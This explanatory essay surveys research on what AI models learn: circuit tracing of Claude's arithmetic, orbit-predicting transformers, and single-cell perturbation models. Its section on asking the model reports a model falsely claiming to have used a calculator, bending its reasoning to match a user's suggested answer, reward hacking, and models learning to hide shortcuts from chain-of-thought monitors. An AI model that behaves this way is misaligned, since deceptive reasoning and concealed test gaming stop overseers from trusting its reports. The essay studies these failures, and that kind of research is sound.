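Suppose we want a feature that is active exactly when the sum is 5. Both terms on the left must then be above zero, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No single step can recognize a sum in general. The model needs an intermediate step that recognizes particular pairs, which the table provides.

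### Switching features off

The graph describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by changing features in the original. For addition, they set features to the negative of their normal activity, which is a stronger intervention than switching them off.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed and the estimate of size stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, which is what it would get by keeping the tens digit and taking the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The experiment is much stronger evidence for two separate paths than for any detailed account of what happens inside either one.

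The addition table is also active outside arithmetic problems. In an academic citation, the "6 plus 9" feature helped the model predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add a duration of about 39 minutes to a starting time of six minutes past the hour.

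This finding is relevant to unseen tasks. Success on sums and on citations depends partly on the same component, so a model's success on sums is some evidence about how it will do on citations. But the model also has to recognize that a citation calls for addition and work out which numbers to add, and the researchers don't know how it does that.

### Another description of the same ability

Kantamneni and Tegmark's description of the mechanism in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) makes it sound much more like an algorithm. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles as it moves forward, and add them by a method called the Clock.

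On a dial with ten marks, 36 points to 6, or 0.6 of a turn, and 59 points to 9, or 0.9 of a turn. Adding the angles gives 1.5 turns, which leaves the hand at 5, the last digit of the answer. On a dial with a hundred marks, the hand goes to 0.36 + 0.59 = 0.95 of a turn, which gives 95. A model with dials of several sizes can combine their readings.

Both research groups studied GPT-J, so the disagreement doesn't come only from using different models. Their descriptions also overlap more than they seem to. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 5 follows a partial rule, and a dial with ten marks would produce the same response. Ameisen and colleagues think their features show roughly the Clock method at high and low precision, but some features, such as one for answers that start with 9, don't fit any dial.

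It matters which description is better, because a dial works the same way for every pair of numbers, while a collection of rules may have gaps. The Clock could still give wrong answers, since a slightly inaccurate angle on the hundred-mark dial gives a neighbouring number.

### What this predicts about untried sums

There are only 10,000 addition problems with two whole numbers from 0 to 99. A computer can test the model on all of them, so nobody needs to understand the mechanism to trust those answers. For numbers up to 999 there are a million problems, and for ten-digit numbers there are about 10²⁰, which is too many to test.

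If the two-path description were complete, it would greatly reduce the testing needed. A model that correctly handles all 100 pairs of last digits, by a path that ignores the other digits, should get the last digit right in every sum. The description also predicts the model's mistakes. If the last digit is right but the estimate of size is off by more than 5, the answer should be wrong by a multiple of ten. A user who saw many answers that were wrong by 3 would have reason to doubt the description.

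But it covers only a small range of numbers. The Llama model reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues used only problems whose numbers and answers stayed within that limit. The model has to write longer answers in pieces, starting from the left, although carrying works from the right. For example, 499,999 + 500,000 is 999,999, but 499,999 + 500,001 is 1,000,000, so changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer. The account of 36 + 59 doesn't explain how a model would deal with this.

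A small network built for the purpose can be described completely. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that its developers trained only to add whole numbers and then verified in full. They inserted it into a larger untrained network and trained the combination to subtract as well, and the new network reused much of the verified part. This is much closer to what engineers mean by verification, but the developers chose the task in advance, so the approach doesn't help with abilities that nobody planned.

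### How much the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published examples from that quarter, and they think they captured only a small part of the mechanism even in those examples.

The second network is also an imperfect copy. Its reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model with their features, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. This figure doesn't describe ordinary text, because they excluded the cases the model got wrong and the easiest cases, in which its confidence was at least 80%.

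To study a single prompt, the researchers add the missing activity back as "error nodes", which they cannot interpret. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original only because they built it to do so. A better test of the copy is to make the same change in both networks and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew substantially over further layers.

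The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)" and did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Researchers can also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for a general "ends in 5" feature, because the texts that activated it fitted both descriptions. They noticed the mistake only because they could run all 10,000 sums and see when the feature was active. This check is impossible for a concept such as a harmful request, because nobody can list every possible input.

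A network with random weights is an obvious control for this kind of error, because it has learned nothing. In 2025, Heap and colleagues used a related tool, the sparse autoencoder, to extract sparse features from random networks. On an automated test of interpretability, these features scored about as well as features from trained networks. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of such autoencoders at random values, and these autoencoders performed nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. Random networks may yield interpretable features partly because they still receive real text, so some of their activity will follow particular words.

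These results mean that a plausible label is weak evidence of what a network has learned. The addition study has stronger evidence because its labels predicted specific changes in the output, such as 1995 becoming 1998, which a meaningless feature would be unlikely to cause.

Most users can't run these tests, which require access to the model's internals. Companies rarely give that access for their best models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), an open-source tool for this kind of analysis, works with openly available models, and its developers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

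### Asking the model

Asking the model how it got its answer is much easier than tracing a graph, but for 36 + 59 the two gave different accounts. When Lindsey and colleagues asked, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer, but the graph showed the same two paths as before and no carrying.

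The reply is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition differently from how it learned to add. Its training data contain many explanations in which people carry the 1, and training rewards the model for producing similar text, whether or not that text describes its own computation.

In that example the model gave its answer before explaining it, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, so those steps can affect the answer. Researchers call such written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

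Lindsey and colleagues found that the same model's reasoning could be faithful or unfaithful. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the square root of 64, according to the graph. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the method could have missed one.

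In another version, the user said they had worked the problem out and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new answer. When the problem used a square root instead of a cosine, the model got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

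Anyone can run that last test without seeing inside a model. A doctor who suspects that a chatbot is only agreeing with the diagnosis in the question can suggest a different one and see whether the reasoning changes to support it. The test can expose some unfaithful reasoning, but passing it doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful when a reader can check the steps. If a model writes out a long addition and every line is correct, the answer is correct, however the network computed it. Faithfulness matters more when the reader wants to learn something the answer doesn't show, such as whether a model passed a programming test by writing a proper solution or by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking.

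Written reasoning has been quite good at revealing reward hacking. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, one language model read the reasoning of another, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. This could catch reward hacking far more effectively than watching only the model's actions and outputs, even when the monitor was a weaker model. *CoT Monitoring* also reports that penalizing models during training whenever their reasoning mentioned a shortcut helped at first, but that with enough training the models learned to hide their intentions and kept taking shortcuts.

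Google accidentally did something similar in one of its training runs, where a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%.

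If that 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have concluded that the problem was getting much smaller.

This was a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to the models people use. Google also did a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

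Leaving the reasoning alone removes one cause of unfaithfulness, but a model may still be able to control what it writes. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, which nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark that measures the ability did not yet exist. Models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (Slashdot, September 2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of written steps. The more a model reasons this way, the less a user can learn from its written reasoning, and the more they have to rely on the kind of internal analysis that worked on a quarter of prompts.

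## A model of planetary orbits that did not learn gravity

Researchers can also test what a network has learned without tracing its internals, by training it a little further on a new task and looking at how it generalizes from a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to a model of planetary orbits, where physicists already know the law the model should have learned.

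In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r². The force F between two bodies grows with their masses m₁ and m₂ and falls with the square of the distance r between them, and G is a constant. The two accounts predict almost the same positions for the planets, but Newton's law also applies to cannonballs and tides, and the tides can't be worked out from Kepler's ellipses.

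Researchers say a network has a world model if it has learned the underlying state of the thing it predicts and uses that state to work out what follows. For a planet, the state is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned something like Newton's mechanics.

### Accurate predictions

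The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of tokens. The bins covered 100 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun, so each bin was about two million kilometres wide. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones, as a language model predicts the next word. The training set contained 20 billion tokens.

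The model predicted orbits very accurately in solar systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller. This would be good validation if the model were used only to predict orbits like these.

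### The inductive bias probe

A few examples always fit more than one rule. If 1 goes to 2 and 2 goes to 4, the rule could be doubling, so that 3 goes to 6, or powers of two, so that 3 goes to 8. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to pick some rules over others when several fit the data. Every learner needs one, because no way of extrapolating beats any other when averaged over all possible rules. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should favour rules that depend on masses, positions and velocities.

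The inductive bias probe tests for this in five steps:

1. Choose a law to test for, and work out the state that belongs to each input.
2. Make many small datasets in which the right output depends only on the state. The rule that connects them differs from one dataset to the next.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Give every copy the same new inputs.
5. Check whether the copies treat inputs in the same state alike and inputs in different states differently.

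The probe measures only which inputs the model groups together. It doesn't score the answers as right or wrong, because several rules may fit a small dataset equally well.

When there are finitely many states and every answer is 0 or 1, two formulas summarize the result. Write φ(x) for the state of input x, and m(x) for the model's answer after fine-tuning on a randomly chosen dataset. The inductive bias towards respecting state is

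R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) ),

and the inductive bias towards distinguishing state is

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

A model needs to do well on both R-IB and D-IB, because one that gives the same answer to every input has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) describes a small example from Vafa. A frog jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it goes. The network receives only the calls, and the state is the pad the frog is on.

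Say there are three pads and the frog starts on pad 1. The calls "right" put it on pad 2, and so do "right, right, left", while "right, right" put it on pad 3. Each dataset labels pads 2 and 3 with a 0 or a 1, which makes four possible datasets. Now imagine a network that has learned to count jumps to the right but ignores jumps to the left. It gives these answers:

| Label of pad 2 | Label of pad 3 | "Right" | "Right, right, left" | "Right, right" |
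|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two sequences end on the same pad, but their answers match in only two of the four datasets, so R-IB is 0.5. Two pairs of sequences end on different pads, which gives eight comparisons across the four datasets. "Right, right" matches "right" twice and "right, right, left" all four times, so six of the eight comparisons match and D-IB is 0.25.

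A network that tracked the pads would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5. Its D-IB couldn't be higher, because half the datasets happen to give both pads the same label. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model.

Two orbits are almost never in exactly the same state, so the researchers use a version of the probe for continuous states. They measure the similarity between the model's answers to two inputs, m(x) and m(x′), as minus the average of (m(x) − m(x′))² over all the datasets. They compute the same quantity for an oracle, a simple program that receives the true state and learns from the same datasets. If the model generalizes as the oracle does, plotting the model's similarities against the oracle's gives a diagonal line.

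### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran the probe with 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and the result was far from the diagonal. The model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor, and many of the predicted forces did not point toward the sun.

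Next they fine-tuned it to predict only the size of the force, on about 9,000 simulated systems. They made this test fairly easy. The model saw two true forces from each test system, so only the distance varied within a system, and they scored it only on states close to ones it had trained on. For each of five samples of solar systems, they then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law the predictions followed.

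| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these is Newton's law, and three of them don't contain the distance. The same search recovered the correct law every time from the predictions of an oracle that received the true state, so the search was capable of finding it.

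I would not read the table as a list of five laws inside the network, though.

Symbolic regression always returns a formula, even when the numbers follow no simple rule, and each of these searches used only 1,000 points. The safer conclusion is that the model's predictions didn't follow Newton's law or any other single law.

Chatbots have read about Newton's law, so Vafa and colleagues gave three from 2025 a smaller version of the task. Each received the positions in an orbit and 10 of the 450 force values, without being told what the values represented, and most of their guesses for the rest were poor. Newer models may well do better. In an example from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had 16 rounds of experiments in a simulated world and then wrote out a complete force law, with a pull inversely proportional to distance, the two-dimensional counterpart of Newton's law. That task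 was different, though, because the model could choose its own experiments and knew it was looking for a law.

### Lily pads and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the frog's calls and on moves in Othello to see whether the problem was specific to orbits. In both settings, at least 99% of each network's top predictions were legal.

On the lily pads, probe scores were high with two or three pads and fell as the row lengthened. With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, where the state is the whole board, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62.

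The networks seem to have grouped boards by which moves were legal next. On a row of five pads, the frog can make the same three moves from pads 2, 3 and 4, so a network can output a legal move without distinguishing between those pads. Vafa and colleagues split the pairs of different Othello boards by whether both boards had the same legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. The other four networks showed the same pattern.

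Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. Training directly pushes a network to learn whatever helps it predict the next move. It pushes the network to learn about squares that don't affect that move only indirectly, because those squares may matter for a later move or because the network uses the same parameters at every position. When they traced these direct and indirect effects through the training of an Othello model, the combined effect was clearly weaker for squares that didn't matter to the next move. So the model does learn something about those squares, but less reliably.

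It is less clear whether the probe predicts success on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks on three new tasks, such as predicting which colour has more pieces on the board. They report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between performance on these tasks and a summary of the probe scores, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and conclude that networks with better scores transfer better.

The published numbers don't support that conclusion. The paper reports the correlations without their signs. When they are recalculated for accuracy across all ten trained and untrained networks, they are nearly the same size but negative, so networks with higher summary scores did worse on the new questions. For example, the transformer with no training on Othello moves scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the probe, better than after training, but answered the question about colours correctly only 75% of the time,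 against 96% for the trained version. R-IB alone does rise with accuracy, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. This is some evidence that the probe measures something useful, but ten networks are too few to settle it.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had built it. They identified three problems, the first being the 7,000 bins.

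A transformer has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, because it starts with an unrelated list of random numbers for each bin. Liu and colleagues examined the published model with linear probes, the simple readouts described earlier, and could recover a bin's true position only with an R² of about 0.86. In the model's representation, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points. Gravity depends on the distance between two bodies, which a network will struggle to work out if it can't place them accurately.

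Using fewer bins improves the map. In experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the map, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. But using fewer bins makes each one wider, and very wide bins make the predictions coarse.

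The network can also take the coordinates as continuous numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and got worse results. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that build up when a model predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so the model learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better results than bins at every training set size they tried.

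This model still didn't represent forces precisely. When its context held the previous 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. The model apparently predicted orbits as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing it.

The last change was to let the model see only two positions. Newton's mechanics needs no more than that, because over a short time step Δt

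next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier, the formula puts its next position at (0.9799, 0.1987). The exact position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

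Two positions aren't enough to fit an ellipse without knowing the law of gravity, so a model with a context of only two positions had to use another method. In this setting, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999, and the R² for the shape of the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

This is good evidence that design influences what a transformer learns, but the results are only loosely comparable with those of the original study. Liu and colleagues used one time interval instead of two, and they gave every system the same central mass, which makes the force depend only on the planet's position. They also didn't run the inductive bias probe, so their results don't show whether the network would use the force to learn a new task.

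### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, raised the different objection that fine-tuning itself may have destroyed what the model had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment and read the force from the model with a linear probe, leaving the model unchanged. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning also made the model's representations of speed and distance less clear, but hardly changed its representation of mass.

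They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. That could explain the bad arrows for our own solar system. It explains the five strange formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of systems with different stars for that test.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a supernova simulation that the original model predicted badly, Internò and colleagues' linear probe had an average error of 140%. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the model learned the new task from scratch.

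The two methods measure different things, and which one matters depends on how the network will be used. A physicist who wants to extract a law from a trained network cares about what a probe can read from it. For someone who plans to fine-tune the network for a new task, it doesn't help much that the original encoded distance if the fine-tuned version no longer does.

### What accuracy did not reveal

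Together, these replies show that transformers can learn Newtonian mechanics. The failure came from a particular combination of bins, long context, training task and fine-tuning. The replies don't show that accurate prediction is evidence of a world model, and Liu and colleagues' results give further reason to doubt that it is. Their long-context model, which fitted ellipses as Kepler did, was less sensitive to noise than the model that computed forces. It therefore predicted distant positions more accurately, and a developer choosing the model with the lowest error would have selected it.

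For many purposes, continuing an ellipse would be the right choice. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, points out that people can catch a ball without knowing any equations, and that several world models may fit one task equally well. To distinguish between them, Liu suggests training on more varied tasks. For example, continuing an ellipse works for a single planet but not for a chaotic system, whose paths are not ellipses.

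Adding physics to the training also helps, but so far only partly. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a similar transformer, again with 7,000 bins. Training it to also predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, cut its average squared error in position from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², although results varied widely between training runs. They then fine-tuned several versions on 25 force values per orbit and scored the direction of the predicted forces, with 1 being perfect. The ordinary model scored 0.34 and the best version scored 0.54, the same score as a force pointing 57 degrees off.

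Larger models and more data aren't a dependable solution either. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026), a benchmark covering eight kinds of physical system and five network designs, reports that scale and extra training improved results under some conditions but didn't reliably make models robust to unfamiliar ones.

### When nobody knows the law

The inductive bias probe can only test for a world model that the tester specifies in advance, a serious limit that Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. They could test for Newtonian mechanics because it was already known. Linear probes have the same limit. Liu and colleagues found ellipses in their network because they looked for the quantities that describe an ellipse. A network that used an unfamiliar but equally good theory could fail every test they ran.

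Vafa told MIT that researchers could use the probe as a test bed, comparing designs and training methods on problems with known answers. They would then have more confidence in using the successful ones on problems whose answers are unknown. That is reasonable, but a design that works for orbits may not work for cells. Some fields offer a partial check, since any protein model, for example, should be consistent with basic chemistry.

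Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a check that does not require a known law. It applies to models that turn each observation into an internal description and predict how that description will change. The tester has the model predict several steps ahead, then gives it the actual observations and compares the predicted descriptions with the ones it produces from those observations. In simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, some models earned high rewards even though their predictions soon diverged from the descriptions based on actual observations.

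But a model that described every situation in the same way would pass this check perfectly, even though it had learned nothing. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also test whether the true state can be read from the description, which requires knowing the true state. When they don't know it, researchers have to change the system and measure what happens. Biologists can do this by switching off a gene, but astronomers can't double the mass of the sun to see how the planets' orbits change.

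## Single-cell models asked about gene knockdowns they have not seen

Biologists can test a model of cells by switching off genes, but they cannot run every such experiment. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the effect of switching one off can vary by cell type. Researchers could use a model that predicted these effects accurately to choose which experiments to run.

A cell copies its active genes into RNA, and the amount of RNA from a gene is called its expression. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the expression of thousands of genes in each cell. In Perturb-seq, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change the activity of a chosen gene, then compare the expression of all genes with that in control cells, where CRISPR has no target. They use CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) to turn a gene down, which is called a knockdown, and a related technique to turn a gene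 up.

### What the models learn from

The two best-known single-cell foundation models are Geneformer (Theodoris et al., 2023) and scGPT (Cui et al., 2024). Each learned by self-supervision from about 30 million unperturbed human cells. Geneformer learns to fill in missing genes in a list that ranks a cell's genes by how strongly it expresses them compared with other cells. scGPT learns to predict hidden expression levels, which are grouped into bins.

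Researchers hope that a network that has learned which genes are expressed together can predict what happens when one of them changes. With Geneformer, a researcher can delete a gene from the list that represents a cell and measure how much the network's internal representation of the cell shifts. Theodoris and colleagues used this method to propose target genes for a heart muscle disease. When they switched off some of those genes in diseased cells in the laboratory, the cells contracted better. scGPT's developers fine-tuned their model on Perturb-seq data to predict gene expression after a gene is changed. Some researchers also interpret these models' attention as a map of which genes control which others.

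A model that predicts gene expression well in undisturbed cells may still fail to predict the effect of a knockdown. Suppose gene C controls both gene A and gene B. In undisturbed cells, A and B rise and fall together, so a network can predict B from A very well, but switching off A does nothing to B. The National Academies' power plant example showed the same difference between observing a system and intervening in it.

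### Using the models without further training

In *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) tested what Geneformer and scGPT had learned before any fine-tuning. Performance without fine-tuning matters most for discovery, because a biologist looking for unknown cell types has no labelled examples of them to fine-tune on.

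The researchers tested each model's embeddings, which are its internal descriptions of cells. Cells of the same type should have similar embeddings, and differences in how laboratories measured the cells should not affect the embeddings. The researchers also compared the models with two established statistical tools and with a simple method that keeps only the genes whose expression varies most between cells.

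Neither model reliably beat the alternatives, and the simple method often did better than both. scGPT was the stronger of the two and did best on some datasets. The researchers also tested scGPT on its own training task, filling in hidden expression levels. It mostly predicted values near the middle of the range whatever the true level was, and did only a little better when it could also use its own embedding of the cell. If a model hasn't learned its training task well, there is less reason to expect that training to produce useful abilities.

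These tests were about sorting cells, though, and a model could be poor at that and still predict knockdowns after fine-tuning.

### Adding two effects

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested models that predict the effects of gene knockdowns in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They compared five foundation models, including scGPT and Geneformer, and two other neural networks with very simple baselines.

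Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' main dataset came from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together in K562, a leukaemia cell line. They fine-tuned the networks on all 100 single genes and half of the pairs, then tested the networks' predictions for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five different random splits.

One baseline predicts that nothing changes. The other adds the two single-gene effects. If x₀ is a gene's expression in control cells, on a logarithmic scale, and x_A and x_B are its expression after turning up A or B alone, the additive prediction for the pair is

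x₀ + (x_A − x₀) + (x_B − x₀) = x_A + x_B − x₀.

If the values are 5 in control cells, 6 with A and 7 with B, the prediction for the pair is 8. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, this means that A doubles the gene's expression, B quadruples it, and the pair is predicted to multiply it by eight. The formula has no parameters to fit and uses no data on pairs, whereas the networks were trained on 62 of them.

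The researchers measured error as the distance between predicted and observed expression across the 1,000 most strongly expressed genes. Every network had a larger error than the additive formula.

The additive formula can't predict the most interesting cases, in which two genes together do something that neither does alone. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such interactions among the 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. That is about 4%, which explains why simple addition is so hard to beat. None of the networks identified these interactions better than the baseline that predicts no change.

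When a single gene was missing from the training data, there were no known responses to add together, so the researchers used the average response to all the training knockdowns as the baseline. They also built a simple linear model. No deep network consistently beat either one. The linear model improved when it used responses to the same knockdowns from a different cell line, and this helped much more than anything learned from large collections of unperturbed cells.

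These baselines serve as controls. If a prediction that ignores which gene was knocked down is as accurate as a network's, the network's small error is no evidence that it has learned anything about that gene.

### How the metric can pick the winner

In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025), Miller and colleagues replied that the fault was often in the scoring. They argue that metrics need controls too. The negative control is the average response, which contains no information about the particular knockdown. The positive control is a repeat of the real experiment, which can be approximated by splitting the cells with the same knockdown into two halves and using one half to predict the other. Miller and colleagues call a metric well calibrated if it scores the repeat clearly better than the average. (This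 is unrelated to the calibration of a forecast's probabilities.) Several common metrics failed this check, and deep models beat the average on those that passed.

Noise can cause a metric to score the average better than a real experiment. Suppose we measure 100 genes and each measurement has random noise with a variance of 1. A knockdown changes five of the genes by 3 units more than the average knockdown does, and the other 95 respond as they do on average. We add up the expected squared errors.

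The average response is off by 3 on the five genes, so each contributes 3² from the wrong prediction and 1 from the noise, or 10. The other 95 contribute 1 each. A repeat of the experiment has no error other than noise, but its noise adds to the noise in the original, so each gene contributes 2. The third row of the table shows an imaginary model that is off by 1 on the five genes and wrongly predicts a change of 2 units in each of the others.

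| Prediction | Error on all 100 genes | Error on the 5 genes that respond |
|---|---|---|
| Average response | 145 | 50 |
| Repeat of the experiment | 200 | 10 |
| Model that predicts too many changes | 485 | 10 |

When the metric counts all 100 genes, the average scores better than a real experiment, and a model could gain little by correctly predicting the knockdown's effects. Counting only the five genes that respond fixes this, but the model then scores as well as the experiment despite being wrong about the other 95 genes, because the second metric excludes them.

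Less noisy data also help. If the noise has variance v, the average scores 100v + 45 and the repeat scores 200v, so the repeat does better when v is below 0.45. Measuring a little over twice as many cells would reduce the noise enough here.

Real datasets also favour the average. Palla's *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* describes a paper called Systema, which found that perturbed cells differ from control cells in ways unrelated to the targeted gene. Interfering with a cell's genes can stress it or change how it divides. A model that learns this general reaction can appear to predict the effect of every knockdown, even if it can't distinguish one gene from another.

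So the reply is right that some of the poor results came from metrics that could barely detect skill. But this doesn't account for the networks' poor results on gene pairs. The baseline there adds the measured effects of the two single knockdowns, so it uses real data on both genes, and a network that beats the average may still lose to it.

### A newer model that beats the average

By late 2026 at least one large model had done better than predicting the average response in a broad comparison. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania. Its developers trained it on more than 564 million cell profiles, then fine-tuned it on 15,905 drugs, gene changes and other perturbations in 235 cell lines. To account for the average-response baseline,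 they trained CellGemma to predict only how a response differs from the average, which excludes the part that all knockdowns share.

Wang and colleagues tested CellGemma in 32 settings and measured the correlation between predicted and observed changes in expression. They reported each result as a share of the highest correlation any model could achieve given the noise in the experiments. CellGemma reached 49%, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best earlier model that covered most of the settings. The table shows the correlations without this adjustment for some of the tests with gene changes.

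| What the model had to predict | CellGemma | Average response | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in K562 cells, both genes seen in training | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Pairs in K562 cells, neither gene seen | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Single unseen genes in K562 cells | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Unseen genes in embryonic stem cells | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

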